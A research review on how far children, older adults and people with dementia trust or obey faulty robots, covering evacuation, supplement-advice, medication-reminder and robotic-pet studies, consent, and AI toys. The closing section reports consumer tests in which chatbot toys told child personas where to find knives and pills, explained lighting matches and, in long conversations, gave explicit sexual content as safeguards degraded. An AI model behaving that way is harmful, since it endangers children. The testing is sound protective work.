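No evacuation experiment with a robot appears to have included children, frail care-home residents or people with dementia. The smoke experiment used mostly college students, participants at the dormitories had an average age of 21, and the online participants averaged about 31. Nayyar and colleagues included people up to age 65, but everyone had to be able to climb stairs. Wagner lists age and disability among the factors researchers should study, and notes that children may need a different style of communication.

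The newest work doesn't fill this gap. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) concerns how groups of robots should make way for people during an evacuation, not whether people should believe the robots.

The closest evidence from older people is a study, cited by Robinette and Howard, in which residents of assisted living facilities judged the visibility of exit signs. Residents with impaired sight could recognise a sign from about 14 metres away, almost as far as those without. Poor eyesight alone may therefore not make residents depend on a robot to find the way out, at least in clear air.

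It is hard to predict whether children would follow a faulty robot in an emergency. They are used to adults giving instructions during fire drills and may treat a robot with flashing lights as another adult in charge. In the daycare experiment by Geiskkovitch and colleagues, a robot's naming errors did not seem to make children less willing to follow its instructions, a result similar to that of the smoke experiment. But Wagner cites research in which children obstructed robots in ordinary settings, and warns that people might do the same during an evacuation. A frightened child might also run from the robot or look for a parent.

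Someone with dementia may have forgotten the robot's earlier mistakes and the door they came in by, which would leave them with less reason to doubt the robot and no familiar way out. They may also not understand the robot's gestures, or may refuse to leave. Older adults without dementia might be more critical, since some lost trust in a robot after it made a medication error. It is unknown whether they would also refuse to follow a robot when an alarm goes off.

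Many care home residents could not leave without help, so a faulty robot might do the most harm by misleading the staff. Wagner warns that rescuers could come to rely on robots to get people out and feel less urgency about helping. Evacuees might also wait for a robot to arrive before leaving. A home could begin testing these risks safely with an announced staff drill in which the robot sometimes points to a blocked corridor.

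## Whether older adults accept a robot's health advice

Researchers in Plymouth ran three small laboratory experiments on how older adults respond to robots in health-related settings. Participants mostly said they were willing to take a robot's advice on supplements, but none of the experiments measured whether anyone would act on bad advice. An older person who asks a robot about vitamins is usually in no hurry and can read the label, ring a pharmacist or ignore the answer.

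### An extra supplement

Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues (2023), in *I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults*, invited 30 people aged 60 to 80 to a laboratory that resembled a living room. Each participant ticked the kinds of symptoms they had experienced in the past week, such as dry skin and blurred vision, or tiredness and confusion. An actor playing a pharmacy dispenser then chose two coloured boxes of pretend supplements to match. Without saying what the supplements were, the dispenser told the participant to ask a Nao robot about their benefits and dose. The researchers left the room, and the robot held the conversation without an operator.

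For half the participants, the robot only gave information about the two boxes. For the other 15, it also used the symptoms they had ticked to recommend a third supplement that the dispenser had not supplied. It told them which box to fetch from a cabinet and offered to explain it, and all 15 asked to hear more.

Before and after the session, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would trust a robot's advice about supplements. Their trust barely changed. The paper's regression coefficients imply that it fell by about 0.13 points in the group that received only information and rose by about 0.33 in the recommendation group, and neither the type of advice nor the session itself had a statistically significant effect. The researchers had expected trust to rise in the information group, because people often prefer information to recommendations.

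The robot therefore lost no measurable trust by going beyond what a human had advised, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. The change in trust in the recommendation group could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.67 points lower to 1.60 points higher than in the information group. Giorgi and colleagues thought a larger study might well find no effect either, but an interval this wide gives little reason to expect that.

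The researchers measured compliance by questionnaire, and only in the recommendation group. On average, these 15 people leaned towards agreeing that they would have taken the extra supplement if it had been real, and that they could trust the robot's advice. They reported little discomfort with robots giving such advice, though their answers on this varied more.

According to the paper's abstract, higher trust led to higher compliance, but the researchers did not test that relationship because the group was too small. The group's average trust and compliance were both fairly high, but this doesn't show that the people who trusted the robot most were also the most willing to take the supplement.

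### Why accepting this advice was not over-trust

The participants had good reasons to accept the robot's advice, so accepting it was not over-reliance. The dispenser had told them that the robot was acting as a professional health adviser. The researchers included this introduction because they expected a human expert's endorsement to make trust more resilient. The robot's answers came from a closed set of facts that the team and outside experts had drawn from National Health Service guidance, so it could not make anything up. The third supplement also suited the symptoms each person had reported.

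Accepting the advice also had no consequences for participants, because the dispenser had strictly told them not to swallow any of the supplements. They were only predicting what they would do with real ones. The experiment can't show whether people accept a robot's advice more or less readily than a person's, because it had no comparison group that received the same recommendation from a human adviser.

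Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how participants would have responded without the dispenser's introduction. If the introduction made people more willing to accept the advice, a similar one could make them more willing to accept advice from a robot that had not earned the title.

Newer health robots may also be less tightly controlled. *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication* is a 2026 pilot study of a robot that uses a language model. Such models can give wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

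Researchers could measure over-trust by having the robot recommend a supplement that does not match the participant's symptoms, with a leaflet in the box that makes the mismatch clear. A human dispenser could give other participants the same bad advice. The researchers would then count how many people in each group pack the box to take home, and stop them before they leave.

### Trust in advice about prescription medicines

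The same 30 people also rated whether they would trust a robot's advice on their overall medication plan, including medicines for severe illness. For ethical reasons, the robot never gave such advice. The table shows the average ratings, with those for the recommendation group back-calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Trust in a robot's advice on medicines (1 to 7) | Before | After |
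|---|---|---|
| Information only | 4.47 | 3.53 |
| Information and a recommendation | 4.13 | 3.60 |

Across both groups, trust fell by an average of 0.73 points, a statistically significant change. Giorgi and colleagues put more emphasis on the fall being significant in the information group but not in the recommendation group. They suggested that a robot that volunteers recommendations may seem more expert, which would help maintain people's trust in it. There is little support for this idea in the results, because both groups ended at almost the same level of trust and the difference between the two falls was not significant.

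The figures also cast doubt on Masala and Giorgi's report that older adults' trust carried over from supplements to medicines for more severe conditions. If that refers to this experiment, it overstates the result, because an accurate session about vitamins left people, on average, less willing to trust a robot about prescription medicines.

This is roughly the caution a selective user should show. Patients in a study cited by Giorgi and colleagues seem to have been similarly selective. More than 90% of the hospitalized children with type 1 diabetes in that study found it acceptable for a robot to advise on blood glucose levels, but fewer accepted its help in calculating insulin doses.

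### After a visible mistake

The main evidence on how older adults react to a robot's mistake with pills comes from an earlier pilot by the same group, *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022). A Nao robot reminded 17 people, most of them over 60, to take a daytime supplement. The researchers had explained beforehand that the blue pill was for daytime and the red one for night, and both pills had labels.

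For ten of the participants, the robot named the red pill and pointed to it. It asked whether the instruction was clear, then corrected itself. Some participants interacted with a warm version that offered a handshake, commented on their mood and apologised with a hand on its chest. Others interacted with a cold version that apologised briefly. Everyone then rated their trust in the robot.

| Average trust (1 to 5) | No error | Error |
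|---|---|---|
| Warm robot | 4.11 (3 people) | 3.12 (4 people) |
| Cold robot | 3.33 (4 people) | 3.11 (6 people) |

After an error, people trusted the warm robot no more than the cold one. But nearly all of the drop in trust was in the warm condition, where trust had started higher. Masala and Giorgi describe the overall drop as significant, although the pilot reported no significance test. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the overall drop at 0.55 points, plus or minus about one point, so it could easily be due to chance. The pilot suggests that a robot's warmth may not make up for a medication mistake, but it is too small to establish this.

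Sociable robots seem to inspire more trust when people have no mistakes to judge them by. Kadylak, Bayles and Rogers (2021), in *Exploring Social and Assistive Domestic Robots for Older Adults*, surveyed older adults online and found that they rated robots with more social abilities as more trustworthy across different types of task. This is compatible with the pilot, in which warmth was associated with higher trust only when the robot made no error. Much like the people surveyed, a new owner can judge a robot by its manner but has no record of its accuracy.

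The error in the pilot was very easy to notice, and the robot pointed it out itself. The ratings therefore suggest how people feel about a mistake they know about, but don't show whether anyone would have taken the wrong pill if the robot had said nothing.

Individual reactions also varied. A 77-year-old man said, "You've got to trust the robot, it's just like (a) human being". An 83-year-old woman who interacted with the cold version felt intimidated by it and called it "irrelevant to my intellectual process of decision-making".

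### Choosing between an accurate robot and a fallible one

*Older Adults’ Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions* (Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's most recent experiment, which let older adults compare two robots directly. Twenty-three healthy people aged 60 to 80 played a word game with a Nao and a Buddy, a wheeled robot with an animated face on a screen. They had to name a city, an animal and an object beginning with a given letter. One robot was always right, while the other made mistakes, such as offering "Pucharest" as a city beginning with P, and admitted them when the accurate robot corrected it. The robots swapped roles for half of the participants.

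Participants trusted the accurate robot more for entertainment and mental exercises, but this effect appeared only in a statistical model that let each person respond differently to the two robots, not in a simpler one. The researchers preferred the more flexible model because it fitted the data better. With 23 participants, though, a result that depends on the choice of model is fragile.

Each participant then chose one robot to lead a mindfulness session. Thirteen chose the accurate robot and ten chose the error-prone one, although the researchers had expected people to prefer the more competent robot for a health-related task. Only seven people based their choice on the robot's knowledge or reliability, while 11 chose mainly by appearance.

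The remaining five chose the error-prone robot because they liked that it made mistakes or that it admitted them. "Because he gets it wrong sometimes," one explained. All five said they trusted it more than the other robot, and three thought it was more intelligent.

Their choice was reasonable for a breathing exercise, because a robot's knowledge of cities has no bearing on it. Feeling the same about a robot that gave advice on medicines would be more worrying. People could come to like, and perhaps trust, a robot that cheerfully admits small mistakes, even if it is no more accurate.

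After the game and the mindfulness session, participants were also more willing than before to use robots for "medicines prescriptions", although neither activity had given them any evidence that a robot was competent with medicines. This increase seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which trust in a robot's advice on medicines fell. However, participants here were asked about their willingness to use robots, not their trust in robots' advice. Neither experiment included a group that answered the questions twice without meeting a robot, so some of the changes may have had other causes.

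It is therefore unclear whether pleasant experiences with a robot make older adults more willing to take its advice about medicines. This matters for companion robots because they could provide such experiences every day.

### Whether age itself makes people more susceptible

*Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2022) found that older adults trusted robots slightly more than younger adults did, as would be expected if age itself made people more open to a robot's influence. The study compared 80 older adults, mostly in their late sixties and seventies, with 123 students in their mid-twenties. Participants watched a robot arm or a small wheeled robot bring plates and cutlery, either in person or on video. Each person saw three versions of the robot that differed in how politely they communicated through a screen.

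Older adults agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the robot in 83% of their ratings, compared with 76% for the students. Kumar and colleagues suggested that older people may know less about how robots can fail. The setting might also have affected the ratings, since the researchers visited older participants at home for the live sessions, whereas the students came to the university and received course credit.

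The robots gave no advice, and people could see whether the right plates had arrived, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to advice that is hard to check. Older adults were also less likely than students to prefer the politest version of the robot (49% compared with 76%), which counts against the idea that older people are easier to win over with politeness.

Other comparisons by age have had mixed results. Giorgi and colleagues cite research in which trust in and acceptance of robots tended to fall with age. Kumar and colleagues cite one study that found similar attitudes among younger, middle-aged and older adults, and another in which people aged 75 to 84 found an exercise robot more useful than people aged 65 to 74 did. In the 2023 supplement experiment, age had only a weak, non-significant relationship with trust, though the participants' age range of 60 to 80 may have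 been too narrow to reveal a relationship.

Many older people are also wary of robots. Gul and colleagues cite research on older adults' distrust of new technology and suggest that designers may add to this distrust by leaving older people out of the early stages of development.

Older people who take part in designing robots seem to accept a robot's help more readily with some tasks than with others. Ostrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults*, worked for a year with 28 people aged 70 to 94. The participants were fairly open to reminders and scheduling, but less willing to share sensitive information with a robot or let it monitor them. Most reacted so badly to the idea of a robot helping with their finances that the researchers dropped the topic after the first interviews. As participants came to understand the robot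 better, they grew more certain of what they wanted from it.

This evidence doesn't support the claim that age alone makes people susceptible. It can't rule the claim out either, because nearly all of it concerns attitudes, and people may follow a robot they say they distrust. Gul and colleagues reviewed 47 studies and describe one that recorded whether participants followed a robot's instructions, in a timed escape-room game.

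A fair comparison would give younger and older adults the same wrong advice and make sure both groups were equally able to check it. Otherwise, older adults might follow the advice because they couldn't see well enough to check it, and researchers could wrongly conclude that they were more credulous.

### Loneliness and isolation

Isolation means having few contacts, while loneliness is the feeling of lacking company. A person can have one without the other, and each could increase a robot's influence in a different way. Isolated people have fewer chances to get a second opinion, so the robot's advice may be the best evidence they have. Lonely people may care more about keeping the robot's approval, and follow its advice even when they could check it.

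These ideas are plausible, but none of the studies described here tests whether lonely people defer more to a robot. The 2025 experiment included loneliness in a mood questionnaire. Before meeting the robots, participants gave average scores of around 1.0 to 1.2, near the bottom of the scale, for loneliness and other negative emotions such as sadness and fear. With so little loneliness in the group, the researchers could hardly have detected an effect on trust, and they did not report looking for one. The pilot and the 2023 experiment reported no measure of loneliness.

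Some evidence addresses disclosure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of loneliness. Participants in Ostrowski and colleagues' research were reluctant to share sensitive information, though they saw some promise in robots that help with emotional wellness or with staying in touch with others. These were stated preferences, and a lonely person might say the same in an interview but still confide in a robot after living with it for weeks.

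An experiment could separate the effects of isolation and loneliness. Researchers would measure both in a group of older adults, then have a robot give everyone some wrong advice that a pharmacist could easily correct. A randomly chosen half would have a phone and a pharmacist's number. If people follow the wrong advice because they lack a second opinion, the phone should help isolated people most. If lonely people kept following the advice despite having the phone, and did so more when the robot could hear their decision, a wish for the robot's approval would be the more likely explanation.

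Isolated older adults would be difficult to recruit. The Plymouth researchers found participants through a housing association, Plymouth Community Homes, and through snowball sampling, in which participants invite people they know. Snowball sampling tends to miss people who know hardly anyone. Participants also had to come to the university, and many were already familiar with robots. Ten of the 30 people in the supplement experiment had taken part in the earlier pilot, and 16 of the 23 in the two-robot experiment had met the group's robots before. Isolated older adults may respond quite differently, and researchers will probably have to visit them at home to find out.

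## When memory loss or dementia makes a robot hard to check

An older woman with a good memory can often catch a robot's mistake about her pills without looking anything up. If it tells her to take a tablet at four and she has taken it at five for years, she knows something is wrong. Memory loss weakens this check. It may also make her forget what she has learned about the robot, including its earlier mistakes and even that it is a machine.

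Suppose a robot gives two reminders a day and one in 50 is wrong, or about 15 a year. A user who catches nine in ten of these mistakes will act on one or two of them a year, while a user who catches one in ten will act on about 13, even though the robot is just as reliable. Telling the second user to rely on their failing memory instead would not help.

Researchers have shown some parts of this mechanism separately. The step from memory loss to obeying a faulty robot is still an inference.

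### How memory loss weakens the check

Mild cognitive impairment can make any device's errors harder to deal with. In *Examining Technology Perspectives of Older Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Schmidt, Isbel and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of what people with the condition thought of technology, excluding people living in residential care. They list difficulties remembering steps, understanding instructions, interpreting feedback and correcting errors. These difficulties make it plausible that someone would miss a robot's mistake, but they don't show that the person would act on it.

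Forgetting a robot's mistakes should also keep trust from falling. The older adults in Plymouth who saw a robot name the wrong pill rated it straight afterwards. A person who has forgotten the mistake by the next morning may trust the robot as much as before. Nobody appears to have tested this with a robot, but there is related evidence about trust in people. *Age and loneliness relate to reduced trust learning* reports that older adults learned less from bad outcomes about whom to trust, even though they began with less trust in strangers. These participants did not have dementia, and the paper notes that there is no evidence that older adults in general are unusually susceptible to consumer fraud.

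Alzheimer's disease can cause false memories as well as memory loss. According to El Haj, Colombel and colleagues (2020), in *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*, patients may have detailed, vivid recollections of events that never happened, perhaps because they find it harder to suppress irrelevant information when they check a memory. If a robot keeps wrongly telling a user "your tablet is at four", she might therefore come to remember her doctor saying four. This is speculation, but it would be a serious problem because her memory would then seem to confirm the robot's mistake.

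Memory problems can also make people trust a robot too little. *Increased memory confidence and delusions in Alzheimer's disease* discusses metamemory, the ability to judge how good one's own memory is. Someone who is wrongly sure she has taken her pill may refuse a correct reminder.

Trust matters as well as memory. In *Inappropriate trusting behaviour in dementia*, Chokesuwattanaskul, Penn and colleagues (2024) asked the carers of 107 patients whether each patient had become too trusting of other people compared with ten years earlier. The patients had Alzheimer's disease or one of three forms of frontotemporal dementia, which usually affects behaviour or language first.

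| Diagnosis | Main early change | Too trusting, according to carers |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Memory | 8 of 34 (24%) |
| Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia | Social conduct | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Semantic variant primary progressive aphasia | Meaning of words | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Nonfluent variant primary progressive aphasia | Producing speech | 4 of 24 (17%) |

The patients with Alzheimer's disease had the lowest typical score on a general test of cognition, but two of the other groups had more misplaced trust, so a cognitive test alone would miss many of the people at risk. Within the Alzheimer's group, though, patients with lower scores tended to have more misplaced trust. The carers described trust in humans, including email scammers, and it is unclear whether the same patients would trust a robot too much.

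### When a robot and its user remember different times

The experiment closest to the pill example used people with no known memory problems. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) recruited 176 adults online, with an average age of 41, and showed them a video of a Furhat robot working as a family's health assistant. The video was filmed from the point of view of a fictional user, who came home from a mindfulness class and asked the robot to record it. The robot did so, then announced that it was 4 PM and time for the user's medicine. The user remembered the time as 5 PM.

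Participants imagined themselves as the user and said when they would take the medicine. Of the 166 who gave one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's and 53 chose the remembered one. Nine others gave a different answer, and one would not take the medicine.

Participants then suggested reasons for the mismatch and picked the likeliest. The table shows the four most common kinds of reason.

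| Likeliest reason | Participants | Took the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user had made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The robot had a fault or wrong information | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else had changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| The clocks or time zone had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |

The user's mistakes included misremembering the time and forgetting that they had edited the schedule. Some participants thought the reminder was wrong because a partner had changed it or a child had altered it while playing.

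Wang and colleagues saw a tendency towards over-trust in these results. The best evidence is that 28 of the 70 people who suspected a fault or someone else's edit still accepted the time the robot gave. The overall figure of 68% is weaker evidence, because the story never established which time was right, and a stored schedule is often a better guide than memory. People also followed the robot much more often when they thought the user was mistaken, as they should. But the questionnaire asked for their decision before their reason, so some may have chosen a reason to fit the decision.

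The researchers varied how the robot explained itself and how sociable it was. The low-transparency version only stated the information, while the high-transparency version answered the user's doubts with details from its records, including a change made on an iPad through a family sharing account. The more sociable version greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured.

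| Version of the robot | Took the robot's time, of those who chose 4 or 5 PM |
|---|---|
| Low transparency | 61 of 83 (73%) |
| High transparency | 52 of 83 (63%) |
| Low sociability | 51 of 82 (62%) |
| High sociability | 62 of 84 (74%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant (p = .183 for transparency and .151 for sociability), but these features may still have an effect. By a rough calculation, the explanation could have reduced reliance on the robot by up to 25 percentage points or increased it by up to three. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the versions either. Participants also did not rate the high-transparency robot as significantly more transparent, so many may not have noticed how much more it explained.

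The explanation did change whom they blamed. Half of those who saw the low-transparency robot thought the user had made a mistake, compared with 22% of those who saw the high-transparency one. The share who suspected someone else's edit rose from 5% to 35%. This matters for people with memory loss. If a robot only repeats a time, the user has to work out who is wrong, and someone who knows her memory is failing may readily blame herself.

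The experiment can't show how often she would do so. Participants had only a fictional user's memory to defend, not their own, and nobody took any medicine. Someone at home could also look at the packet, but participants who wanted to do that had to answer "Other". The experiment had no comparison with a human assistant who gave the same time.

### What people with cognitive impairment have done with robots

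No published experiment appears to have measured how many people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia go along with a robot's wrong answers or advice. The available studies examine whether these people like, understand or benefit from robots.

There is some evidence that people with dementia follow correct prompts from a machine. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested an automated system, not a robot, with six people with moderate-to-severe dementia. The system used recorded sound and video to guide them through washing their hands. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* reports that the participants completed 11% more of the steps on their own and needed 60% fewer interactions with professional carers.

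Very confused people may ignore a robot's help. *Conversational System as Assistant Tool in Reminiscence Therapy* describes a study by Rudzicz and colleagues of ED, a mobile robot that watched ten people with Alzheimer's disease perform tasks and gave them spoken prompts. Those with high levels of confusion were very likely to ignore its offers of help, which accounted for 40% of cases.

Together, these small studies suggest that the danger may not rise steadily as dementia gets worse. To obey an instruction, a person has to understand it and remember it long enough to carry it out. Those most at risk from bad advice may be people who can still follow an instruction but can no longer tell whether it is right. Testing this hypothesis would require a study that compared people at several stages of dementia.

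People with milder impairment are not always keen on robots. In *Acceptance of an assistive robot in older adults*, Wu, Wrobel and colleagues (2014) invited six people with mild cognitive impairment and five without it to use a robot called Kompaï once a week for four weeks. It offered a calendar, medication reminders, games and video calls. Both groups found it amusing but had little intention of using it, and their ratings did not differ significantly. "Fundamentally, it's just a robot," said one 76-year-old with mild cognitive impairment. The impaired group took longer over their tasks after a week away from the robot, although they made no more errors. There was no sign that mild impairment made people fonder of the robot, but a person can dislike a reminder robot and still believe what it tells them.

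*Older people with mild cognitive impairment engaged by social robot-based intervention* (2026) reports on a larger, six-month trial in Italy, Switzerland and Norway, where participants attended weekly group sessions led by a robot and used a tablet and activity tracker at home. Of the 50 people who enrolled, 44 finished, including only eight in the control group. Those who used the technology complained slightly less about their memory, but their scores on a cognitive test did not improve. Loneliness fell in the Italian group and rose in the Swiss one. The trial assessed benefits and ease of use, not whether months with a robot made anyone more willing to accept its mistakes.

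Other research measures trust by questionnaire or leaves out the intended users. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, 11 people with dementia and 11 carers tried three conversational systems and rated them, with the carers answering partly by imagining the technology in their own setting. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) presents a robot that helps people with dementia take their medicines and adapts how much help it gives, but its developers evaluated it with healthy adults and people involved in dementia care. Severe impairment is studied even less often. The two studies of mild cognitive impairment did not set out to include it, and people with severe dementia might not be able to complete a trust questionnaire.

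Field tests also show how a supervisor can help. In *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026), a robot led older adults through physical tests with a therapist present. One participant, whose thinking was impaired after a recent stroke, had difficulty understanding the robot's instructions. Another time, the robot failed to say "You can start" before a test of standing up from a chair, so the therapist gave the signal. A user alone at home might have waited or guessed when to start.

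A study could test the missing step with a harmless object. Participants could watch a carer put biscuits in a blue tin and, ten minutes later, hear a robot say that the biscuits are in a red one. Half the participants would have a note on the table with the right answer. If far fewer of them looked in the red tin, the others were probably following the robot because they had forgotten where the biscuits were. Some participants should hear the same mistake from a person instead, to show whether people respond differently to a robot.

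### Robotic pets and the dispute over deception

Most research on what people with dementia believe about robots covers their beliefs about the robots themselves, not whether they believe what the robots say. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies with 558 participants. In the 14 studies that reported dementia severity, only 13% of the participants classified had severe dementia.

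People's beliefs about whether a robot was alive often wavered. A hospital patient called Max asked PARO, the robotic seal, whether it liked him, and when it cooed and looked at him, he cheered, "Yes, you like me." Another person told PARO that he loved it, and also said, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." In a different study, people with mild dementia knew that PARO was a robot but chose to treat it as a real seal. One participant in a Swedish study thought a robotic cat was real on some days and mechanical on others.

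Some people seemed to really believe the robots were alive. Care home residents asked about feeding a robotic cat or letting it out. A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, and a staff member thought she was checking its nappy.

Carers sometimes encouraged these beliefs. Thirteen studies described how carers talked about the robot. In five, carers kept up the illusion, for example by saying that PARO seemed to like someone. In eight, they gave more neutral or truthful explanations. None of the 26 studies reported telling participants afterwards what the robot was.

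Wang, Perugia and colleagues explain that philosophers disagree about whether this is deception. For Matthias, a robot deceives if it suggests a mental or emotional capacity that it lacks. By that standard, PARO deceives everyone who thinks it likes them. Sorell and Draper call it deception only when a robot's design misleads someone into believing that it is a real person or animal, so under their definition PARO does not deceive the person who talks about its batteries.

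Those who defend the illusion can point out that dementia care already involves some deception. One man's wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping, and she felt sure he would soon be back. Correcting a false belief can cause distress, and the person may forget the correction and have to hear it again. If a robot seal calms someone who is frightened, insisting that it is a machine may seem cruel. Many of the reviewed studies described better moods, less loneliness or more conversation.

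The evidence for these benefits is weaker than it sounds. Only nine studies measured them quantitatively, and several improvements were not statistically significant, including reductions in agitation in two studies. The defence also needs evidence that people would get less comfort if they knew the truth. Some people enjoyed PARO while knowing it was a robot, so the comfort does not always depend on a false belief.

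Critics object that the illusion can wrong people even if it makes them happy, because others decide what they may know about their own lives. The Sharkeys similarly worry that robot care could infantilise older people. The illusion can also cause distress. Some people thought a meowing robotic cat wanted something and became upset when they could not provide it. Another person screamed and searched for a robotic dog while it was away for cleaning and new batteries.

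Wang, Perugia and colleagues argue that treating a robot as alive becomes a moral problem when the person is not knowingly playing along. People without dementia also talk to robots as if to living things, much as they cry at films. The researchers argue that a fast, intuitive judgment ("it's purring, so it's calm") becomes a false belief when slower reasoning does not correct it, and that dementia can make this correction less reliable. They would still allow a robot that deceives someone in this way if the therapeutic benefit greatly exceeded the ethical risks. They suggest that carers check how the person is that day, describe the robot's functions in plain words and go along with a false belief without reinforcing it.

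This compromise is sensible but hard to apply. Carers would need to know whether someone who talks to a robot seal is pretending, but most of the reviewed evidence comes from observations by researchers and carers rather than from people with dementia describing their experience.

### Believing in the seal and believing the answer

Mistaking a robot for an animal is a different error from believing a robot's false statement. A man may be convinced that PARO is alive, but it can't give him bad medical advice because it doesn't speak. Someone else may know that her reminder robot is a machine and obey it because she expects machines to keep accurate records. The participants who accepted the 4 PM reminder knew they were watching a robot.

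The two errors also need different corrections. Telling a user that her robot is not a person doesn't help her judge whether its medication schedule is right. Showing her the prescription corrects a mistake about when to take a pill, whatever she believes about the robot.

A false belief about a robotic pet can change what a person does. According to Wang, Perugia and colleagues, carers got someone out of bed in the morning by saying that the robotic cat was waiting. The cat gave no advice, but the person's concern for it made them easier to persuade. The carers used this for a good purpose, but others might not. The risk would be greater with a robot that could talk. A user who believed the robot was a child who needed her might do what it asked out of affection, even when she could see that the request was odd. This is an inference from how people treated silent or babbling robots, since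 the reviewed studies did not test whether such beliefs made people obey.

### Who can consent to the robot

Informed consent usually means agreeing to something after learning what it involves and understanding the risks. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that social robots make this difficult for everyone. Information is not enough if people can't make sense of it. They give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising the surgeon will remove an entire organ. A robot can be just as misleading if it closes its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body stays on.

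Even people who understand the facts may not act on them. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants knew they could stop a series of tedious tasks at any time. When they tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed.

A user with memory loss would need to understand at least that the companion is a machine, that its advice can be wrong and that she can refuse it. She would also need to know who can see its recordings or change its information. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues warn that an abusive member of the household could alter a health robot's settings to harm someone. A user who has forgotten that others can edit her schedule would have little reason to suspect tampering.

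What a person with dementia can understand may depend on the decision. She may know whether she wants a robotic cat on her lap but be unable to weigh up a company's right to keep recordings of her voice. Her understanding may also change from day to day, as it did for the participant who sometimes took a robotic cat for a real one. A form she signed when her understanding was good is therefore weak evidence of what she accepts when it is worse. Berzuk and colleagues cite DiPaola and Calo's argument that the law tends to treat vulnerability as fixed, although it depends on circumstances and a product's design can increase it. Carers can partly allow for changes in her understanding by asking her again at each session and treating it as a refusal if she pushes the robot away.

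A relative can fill some of the gaps. Depending on local law and any power of attorney, a daughter may be able to accept the contract, and she may know what her mother would have wanted before she became ill. She can also compare the robot's schedule with the prescription. But she may have little choice about accepting the terms. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a parent who feels obliged to accept a company's terms because an autistic child needs the robot. A daughter may feel the same if the alternative is moving her mother into a care home.

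The daughter's signature doesn't help her mother understand the robot, and it doesn't count as her mother's consent if her mother later refuses. Her mother also can no longer use her memory to check what the robot tells her, so if it gives the wrong time at four o'clock, someone has to notice before she takes the pill.

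## Influence of talking toys and companion robots at home

Most experiments on whether people follow a robot's wrong answers lasted a single session. A companion robot may stay in the same home for years, but no published study appears to have tracked whether its owner becomes more or less willing to accept its mistakes. Research outside the laboratory has mainly examined what talking toys say, how young children play with them and how older people feel about living with a robot, and there is much less evidence on whether people act on bad advice from a toy or robot.

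### How months with a robot could change its influence

Attachment could strengthen normative influence. A child who has just met a robot has little reason to care about its approval, but one who has slept beside it for a year may not want to disappoint it. A robot's memory of past conversations could deepen the attachment. According to *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), even Hello Barbie, a 2015 talking doll limited to pre-written lines, could bring up details from conversations weeks earlier. A robot that remembers a grandson's name may seem to know its owner well, but this is no evidence that it has any information about her medicines.

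Relying on a robot every day could increase its informational influence. Someone who lets a robot keep track of her appointments may stop writing them on a calendar and then have nothing to check its reminders against. If she lives alone, nobody else is likely to notice a mistake either.

Other changes would weaken a robot's influence. Its novelty can wear off, as ifbot's did at the Japanese care home, and an owner who notices repeated errors may come to doubt the robot.

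A robot can become less persuasive and still do more harm in total, because people ask it many more questions at home. Suppose a toy gives one dangerous answer in 1,000 and a child asks it 20 questions a day. The chance of a dangerous answer on any day is about 2%. Over 180 days, the child can expect three or four dangerous answers, and the chance of at least one is 97%. Even if she were only a tenth as likely to act on each answer as she was on the first day, her risk over the whole period would be about 18 times the first day's risk.

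### What AI toys told testers in 2025

The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, bought four toys with AI chatbots for its 2025 tests. One, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to test. The others were Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket that Curio markets for ages 3 to 12; Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy; and Miko 3, a $199 wheeled robot with a face on a screen, marketed for ages 5 to 10.

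The researchers asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. The researchers also brought up sex, drugs and violence, in both short exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour. The table includes two toys from PIRG's 2026 tests, as described in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

| Toy and year | Dangerous objects | Sexual and other mature topics |
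|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2025 | Said where to find plastic bags | Usually changed the subject |
| Miko 3, 2025 | Said where to find plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the user to a grown-up |
| Kumma, 2025 | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and how to light a match | Gave explicit answers in long conversations |
| GoLabs AI Panda, 2026 | Listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match | Gave explicit answers |
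| Alilo Smart AI Bunny, 2026 | Said where to find knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags | Gave explicit answers |

Kumma's safeguards broke down as conversations went on. After a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In another conversation, it brought up sexual role play between teachers and students and between parents and children, which the researcher had not mentioned.

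Kumma gave inappropriate responses with more than one language model. The explicit conversations occurred with its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear also said that matches were for grown-ups and then explained step by step how to light one, while running a Mistral model that owners could select on a web page.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a toy with a longer memory may be harder to keep safe, though it may also be better company. Miko 3 normally remembered nothing from one prompt to the next, so its conversations had little chance to drift.

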